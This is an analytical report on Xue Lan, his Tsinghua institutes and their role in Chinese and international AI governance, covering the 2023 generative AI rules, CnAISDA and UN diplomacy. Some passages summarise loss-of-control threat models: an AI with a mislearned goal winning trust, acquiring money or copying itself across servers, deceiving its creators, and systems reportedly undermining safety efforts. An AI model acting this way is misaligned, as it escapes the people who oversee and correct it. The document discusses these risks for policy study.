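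The committee has no formal place in the review system. Under the 2023 measures, the ministry should consult another body, the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, on important matters. Since 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has led the work on AI ethics with other departments, while the science ministry coordinates science ethics as a whole. People can still carry ideas between these bodies. For example, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences belongs to both the expert committee and an AI ethics sub-committee, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*.

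### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The rules on generative AI are a better test of influence because the government published both a draft and a final text. The CAC alone issued the draft on 11 April 2023, after ChatGPT prompted a rush of similar Chinese products. The draft would have made companies responsible for what their systems produced and set strict conditions for training data, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 13 July.

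*China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) compares the draft and final versions of the measures. The draft had no exemption for research or internal use. The final text exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore test a model, and a factory can use one privately, without falling under the measures.

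The draft also required every provider to report a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithms before offering a service to the public. The final version requires these steps only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, and no longer explicitly says that they must come before launch. The change probably helped makers of specialised business tools more than makers of popular chatbots, since chatbots could easily count as able to influence public opinion.

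The penalties became lighter too. The final text dropped the draft's fines and regulators' power to end a provider's use of generative AI, as PwC noted in a client summary. Where no other law sets a punishment, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

The agencies relaxed only some of the rules. They removed a clause that made providers check users' real names, but they kept the requirement to uphold "core socialist values" and extended the ban on discrimination beyond race, nationality and gender to age, occupation, health and other grounds.

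The known public remarks by Xue and Liang do not explain these changes. Cai's *AI developers must ‘learn to dance with shackles on’* reports that soon after the draft appeared, Xue told the South China Morning Post that the ChatGPT breakthrough had made people see AI as the leading technology of the fourth industrial revolution. He did not address any clause of the draft in that remark.

On 30 August, after the measures had taken effect, Liang, speaking as deputy director of CISTP, told Science and Technology Daily that regulators were adopting a more flexible way to deal with the unpredictable effects of generative AI (Gong, 2023, *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*). His description fits agile governance well, but he was interpreting a decision the government had already made.

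Public comments closed on 10 May (Sun and Zeng, 2023, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*), and the CAC approved the measures only 13 days later, on 23 May, according to the decree. Advice could still have reached the CAC privately or through the six other agencies whose consent it obtained before publication in July. It is unclear whether the text changed during those last weeks.

The softening has simpler explanations than advice from Tsinghua. Companies and legal experts had objected in public, and lawyers at Han Kun thought the agencies had revised the draft substantially in response to feedback (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023). The government also wanted growth. Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies the day before the final text came out. The state planning agency, which had just endorsed some of those companies' technology projects, was one of the new signatories. Kawashima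 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, similarly describes an abrupt turn from a draft dominated by control to a text that made more room for innovation.

Officials worried about growth could have made the same changes without reading anything by Xue. Unlike the draft, the final text also cites the Law on Science and Technology Progress. CISTP had worked on that law earlier, but there is no known link between that work and the added citation.

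### What outside analysts conclude

Sheehan makes the best case that scholars such as Xue and Liang matter. He describes Chinese AI policy as passing through a funnel with four layers. First, an event occurs, such as the release of ChatGPT. Xi's priorities and party ideology then affect whether officials see it as a problem, and what kind. Scholars, companies and journalists argue over what to do, and ministries turn some of their proposals into rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers.

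Sheehan names two think tanks as notable contributors to this process, I-AIIG and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which the industry ministry supervises. He calls the academy "particularly influential" and says it has worked closely with the CAC on AI projects. The reports he credits to I-AIIG are good evidence that it took part in the process but weaker evidence that it changed the result.

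Sheehan's second study, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), gives examples of traceable influence. In 2020, a magazine article exposed the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery workers. The article drew on research by Chinese labour sociologists and caused a public outcry. Within a year, regulators had added protections for these workers to their rules on recommendation algorithms. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to call synthetic media "deep synthesis", a more neutral term than "deepfakes".

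In both examples, outsiders put forward a specific concern or phrase before it appeared in a regulation. There is no public evidence as specific for Xue, Liang or CISTP. The committee's call for controllable and trustworthy AI comes closest, but Xi's earlier speech makes its origin uncertain.

Xue's committee is attached to the science ministry, which did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or synthetic media. The CAC led those rules, and the industry ministry now has the main role in AI ethics. This is a good reason to doubt that committee documents lead directly to binding rules. It is a weaker argument against Xue's personal influence, since he is also a State Council counsellor, and the science ministry did sign the 2023 rules on generative AI.

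Even people close to the debate had trouble predicting its outcome. In 2023 Chinese scholars expected a comprehensive AI law, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear that year or the next, but China still had no such law in April 2026. Scholars can help put an idea on the agenda, but the party and government decide whether and when to act on it.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Internal reports and leaders' comments on them are confidential, so a scholar's public silence about a clause is only weak evidence that he had no view on it or gave no advice.

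The published record has the opposite problem, because much of it explains policies after their release. In February 2025, Liang again presented official policy, arguing in China Daily that China offers the world a more open, fair and effective path for AI governance. A favourable interview after a policy is published would look much the same whether he sincerely agreed with the policy, had helped to make it, or both.

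Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence, because so many people use the same vocabulary. "Controllable" AI appears in Xi's speech, the committee's documents and the ethics review measures, and scholars sometimes take up phrases that officials introduced. A dated proposal for a specific change, followed by a new draft that adopts it, would be better evidence. Even this method would miss cases where a scholar persuaded officials to drop a clause before the first draft came out, because the published texts would show no change.

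## What part does it play in international AI safety and governance?

Xue does most of his international work on AI as head of I-AIIG. He has signed several statements by scientists on extreme AI risks, which list him under I-AIIG or Schwarzman College. I-AIIG also helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. CISTP has no visible role in CnAISDA. Xue and I-AIIG hold positions on global governance close to the Chinese government's. They want the United Nations at the centre and more help for developing countries.

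### Extreme risks

Xue's best-known text on AI risk is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), written with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues and published in the journal Science in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton pioneered deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Xue, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, three of their 23 co-authors, were at Tsinghua. *Managing extreme AI risks* said that AI systems able to outperform people in many critical fields might arrive within this decade or the next, and estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety.

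People could lose control of such systems because of a flaw in training. Developers reward a system for something they can measure, which rarely matches exactly what they want, and the training data never cover every situation the system will meet. A capable system that learned the wrong goal might win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself across servers so that nobody could stop it. People could also give control away. If an AI works faster and more cheaply than staff, a company or army that insists on checking the AI's decisions may lose to a rival that does not. The authors thought that, at worst, the result could be human extinction.

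They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to set up expert regulators that could act quickly, protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers and require developers to give outside auditors deep access to frontier models from the start of development. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their system keeps risk within acceptable limits. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to make advance commitments like those in frontier safety policies.

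The paper's proposal for requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows fits agile governance well. But licences and a burden of proof on developers are much heavier than the light tools Xue would normally start with. According to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he told a meeting in Washington that he makes an exception to his preference for light tools when there is "clear danger to public interests". That exception leaves room for strict rules on frontier AI, but it is hard to apply because the danger from a new model may not be clear until it is too late.

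In a July 2026 interview with the party newspaper People's Daily, which Pekingnology (2026) translated, Xue divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, by which he meant AI's effects on different parts of society. He called loss of control the most concerning. He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, while systemic effects were only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a large scale.

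The interviewer also asked whether a pause in AI development could work. Xue did not answer directly, but described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. He called this "a stage that must be avoided" but gave no test for when it begins. That would be hard to tell in practice because developers hand over engineering work gradually, and Bengio and colleagues had already noted that AI assistants were helping to automate programming and chip design. A company could have an engineer approve each change even if nobody there understood the changes.

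### Red lines and a global public good

Xue had signed a statement against unsupervised self-improvement more than two years earlier, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell began these meetings of scientists and governance experts, mostly from China and Western countries, in October 2023. Xue did not sign the first IDAIS statement, but he signed the next three.

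The first of the three statements Xue signed came from Beijing in March 2024 and set out "red lines" that no AI system should cross. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, one was that a system should not "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories also wanted to prohibit systems that seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

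In Venice that September, the scientists discussed how governments might enforce such limits. They called for international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways to verify what developers and states say about their systems, which is especially difficult. Bengio and colleagues warned that tests can reveal a dangerous ability in a model but cannot reliably rule one out, so a red line needs a wide safety margin.

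By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories thought some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked governments to make developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and called for an international body to coordinate standards and verify compliance with red lines. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Xue among the signatories, along with two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, participants took their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

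A fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt mainly with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang as signatories but does not mention Xue.

Xue has also worked on the idea of AI safety as a global public good. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, name him as lead drafter of a paper on the subject that several Chinese institutions published in July 2024. In economics, a public good is something that everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air. Each country is therefore tempted to let others pay, and all of them end up with too little. If AI safety is a public good, even rivals have a reason to share the work, since a method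 that stops a dangerous model in one country protects the rest.

The Venice signatories used the same phrase two months after the Chinese paper. Xue worked on both, so he is one likely link between them. The idea has limits because some safety research is risky to share. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers worry about technical cooperation with China partly because it could improve capabilities that also have military uses.

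### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and other countries followed. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that China had no official counterpart and was outside the international network these institutes formed. Several Chinese groups seem to have competed for the role in 2024, and some set up websites claiming it.

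CnAISDA's founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development. I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted its launch in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

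At the launch, CnAISDA presented a six-point proposal. The proposal called for the UN to be the main forum for governance, with safety institutes sharing their methods and discussing common risks. It also called for joint action against disinformation and terrorist or criminal use of AI. Scientists and governments would agree on red lines and set early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The other points were information sharing, joint research with expert panels to assess risks, and help for countries with less developed AI.

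CnAISDA also wanted the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. This aim is in tension with China's position as a leading developer of open models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who publicly championed CnAISDA, defended open models in an article about the launch. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find their faults.

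Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad. When they wrote in June 2025, it had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and a budget of about £50 million a year. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. It did not test frontier models, but some of its members did, and their tests included checks on whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

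Singer and colleagues think this design suits the government because it gives other countries someone to talk to, spares officials from choosing one Chinese institute over the rest, and puts no new safety requirements on Chinese developers. They could not establish which part of the government supports CnAISDA, though they suggest the state planning agency as one possibility.

I-AIIG's own strengths suit this diplomatic role. In October 2024, before CnAISDA existed, Elmgren and Guest looked for Chinese bodies that foreign safety institutes might work with in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They chose I-AIIG as one of the five most promising, but only for international cooperation. Because it does policy research, they did not recommend it for testing models or writing technical standards. They cited its leaders' public concern about extreme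 risks, good connections with policymakers and part in unofficial talks with foreign experts. They also cited a session on frontier AI safety at its 2023 forum, which included participants from Western institutions such as the AI company Anthropic. Elmgren and Guest also co-wrote the Carnegie study, so the two assessments are not independent.

CnAISDA has remained active since then, mostly by hosting meetings. In July 2025 it ran the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary written after that conference, described obstacles that CnAISDA still faced in gaining real influence.

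At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA organised a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with I-AIIG among the co-hosts. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from the United States, Britain and India, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao presented a Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models, and Xue spoke about measuring countries' AI capacity. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. The technical work at the meeting thus came from CnAISDA's members, which is consistent with what Singer and colleagues had found a year earlier.

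### The United Nations and a new organisation

China's official position on global AI governance starts from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It says that AI should serve people and that all countries should take part in governing it, gradually and by consensus. I-AIIG supported the initiative in a mid-2024 draft report with Alibaba, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"). Two Alibaba staff and two I-AIIG researchers wrote it, and Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian reviewed it.

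The report proposed that countries first build an open forum within the UN, then use it as the basis for agreements between smaller groups. It also proposed a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Developing countries would get a stronger voice and better access to computing power and data, and governments would discuss accepting one another's safety assessments.

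They also urged patience with regulation. They accepted that loss of control could have catastrophic effects, but warned that exaggerated expectations of AI could lead governments to regulate too much and too early. They wrote that failure to develop is the greatest risk of all. That view is hard to reconcile with the Science paper, which they list among their references. Xue and his co-authors wrote there that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". Alibaba's part in the report may help explain the difference. The report has a separate box praising Alibaba's Qwen models, and the company would bear some of the cost of early rules.

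I-AIIG also takes part in UN discussions. Xue spoke at a consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum for governments and other groups. I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026) reports that he asked for rules that limit risks and leave room for innovation, and for national systems that can work together. When the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held an official side event on scientific cooperation for safe AI. I-AIIG also ran a session in New York during the UN General Assembly that September.

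Xue values the UN but doubts that it can govern AI alone. In his October 2026 article, he argued that the UN is good at listening to countries and building agreement, but that it lacks the resources to carry out decisions and its strict procedures may be too slow for AI. International AI summits set agendas but bind nobody. Companies' self-regulation is flexible, but companies are not accountable to the public for it. Xue thinks the system lacks a body with both legitimacy and the capacity to act.

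Xue hopes the World AI Cooperation Organization will help to fill this gap. China proposed it at the 2025 World AI Conference, with few details, and launched it in Shanghai in July 2026. It had 29 founding members, mostly developing countries, and eight more had joined by October. Xue told People's Daily that people who saw it as a replacement for the UN had completely misunderstood it. The UN has 193 members and can put moral pressure on a country that ignores its decisions, while the new organisation is supposed to turn ideas into practical projects.

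He suggests starting with two projects. One is for countries to recognise one another's safety tests, because the same model can now get results in different countries that aren't comparable. The other is large-scale training in the use of open models, building on the popularity of Chinese ones. The training suits the organisation's membership better than the testing. Xue says that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop the largest models, so mutual recognition would achieve little for frontier safety unless American institutions took part.

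He would have the major powers discuss the most sensitive questions among themselves and have bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization set technical standards. He admits that this division of work could fragment governance further unless countries also agree on how one body's standards gain acceptance in another.

I-AIIG's summer forum gives it a regular place at the World AI Conference, where the Chinese government now announces much of its AI diplomacy. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called on countries to "pursue agile governance" and to keep AI under human control. Both phrases appear in the expert committee's documents, but by 2026 they were standard official language.

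### The United States

The Washington meeting where Xue explained agile governance took place on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, and I-AIIG published his answers two weeks later. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired the meeting, which was titled "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Zeng Yi, who sits on the expert committee with Xue.

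Sanders asked whether countries had cooperated on AI as they did to prevent nuclear war and fight pandemics. Xue replied that they had tried, but not enough and not very effectively. He blamed the pacing problem, the difficulty of foreseeing uncertain risks, and the geopolitics that keeps the major AI countries from designing effective safeguards together. He also told Sanders that China's system of rules "still has weaknesses and problems", but did not name them.

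Xue rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. In his view, the real race is among companies, to offer better products while keeping the risks to society low. Most leading companies are now American or Chinese, he said, but a disruptive invention could put others in the lead. He wanted the two countries to work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency procedures, and to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

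This usefully corrects the belief that one country must win, but it does not remove the danger. According to the *Science* paper, competitive pressure could lead companies, governments and armies to neglect safety. A race among companies alone can create that pressure.

Xue was more critical of the United States when he addressed Chinese readers. In July he told People's Daily that there was little reason to expect more from the United States on global AI governance at present, and that this made Chinese leadership all the more important. In October he accused the leading technological powers of using the language of governance to disguise a technology blockade. His examples, such as export controls and the "full-stack" export of AI, clearly referred to US policy.

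But his practical advice hardly changed. The two countries' presidents had agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, and Xue expected an early priority to be a system for telling each other about risks from frontier models. He called this technical and non-political, which seems optimistic because a government would have to reveal what its companies' newest models can do. Xue's own example of a dangerous capability is the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software security flaws on a large scale, which any intelligence agency would want to know about.

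### Shared concern and state diplomacy

Xue and his colleagues may do this work because they are sincerely worried about risks that China shares with other countries. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, think that the experts behind CnAISDA "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". Xue has repeatedly signed warnings about such risks since 2024, and he has told both a Chinese party newspaper and foreign audiences that loss of control is a serious danger. The statements he signed call for compulsory testing and for limits on what any developer may build, which would also burden Chinese companies.

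*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, takes Chinese statements as a sign of a real wish to coordinate. It quotes Zeng and Xue from the Capitol Hill meeting. Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, while Xue's quoted remark is about fragmented international agreements. Xue's signatures and interview are therefore better evidence of his own concern than that remark.

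The other reading is that the work mainly serves Chinese diplomacy. I-AIIG's stated purpose includes supporting China's role in global governance, and it describes CnAISDA as "representing China". Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in international discussions. They also note that "safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name and after it in the Chinese one. Xue's positions on the UN, developing countries and the new organisation match official policy, and in the July interview he said that helping other countries adopt AI would create opportunities for Chinese companies.

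His October article supports this reading most directly. He wrote that China was offering the world safety governance just as less of it was coming from elsewhere. He called the timing strategic and a key reason other countries had welcomed China's proposals. He praised Xi's plan at length and criticised American and European policy, but no Chinese policy.

The two readings are compatible. A scholar who fears loss of control may well think that official diplomacy is the best way to reduce the risk, and the government can use his reputation without being as concerned as he is. That difference would matter when safety and national interest conflict, most likely over open models. Xue wants the World AI Cooperation Organization to spread the use of Chinese open models and also to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. If a popular open model turned out to be useful for making such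 weapons, those aims would conflict, and Xue does not settle in his article which should come first.
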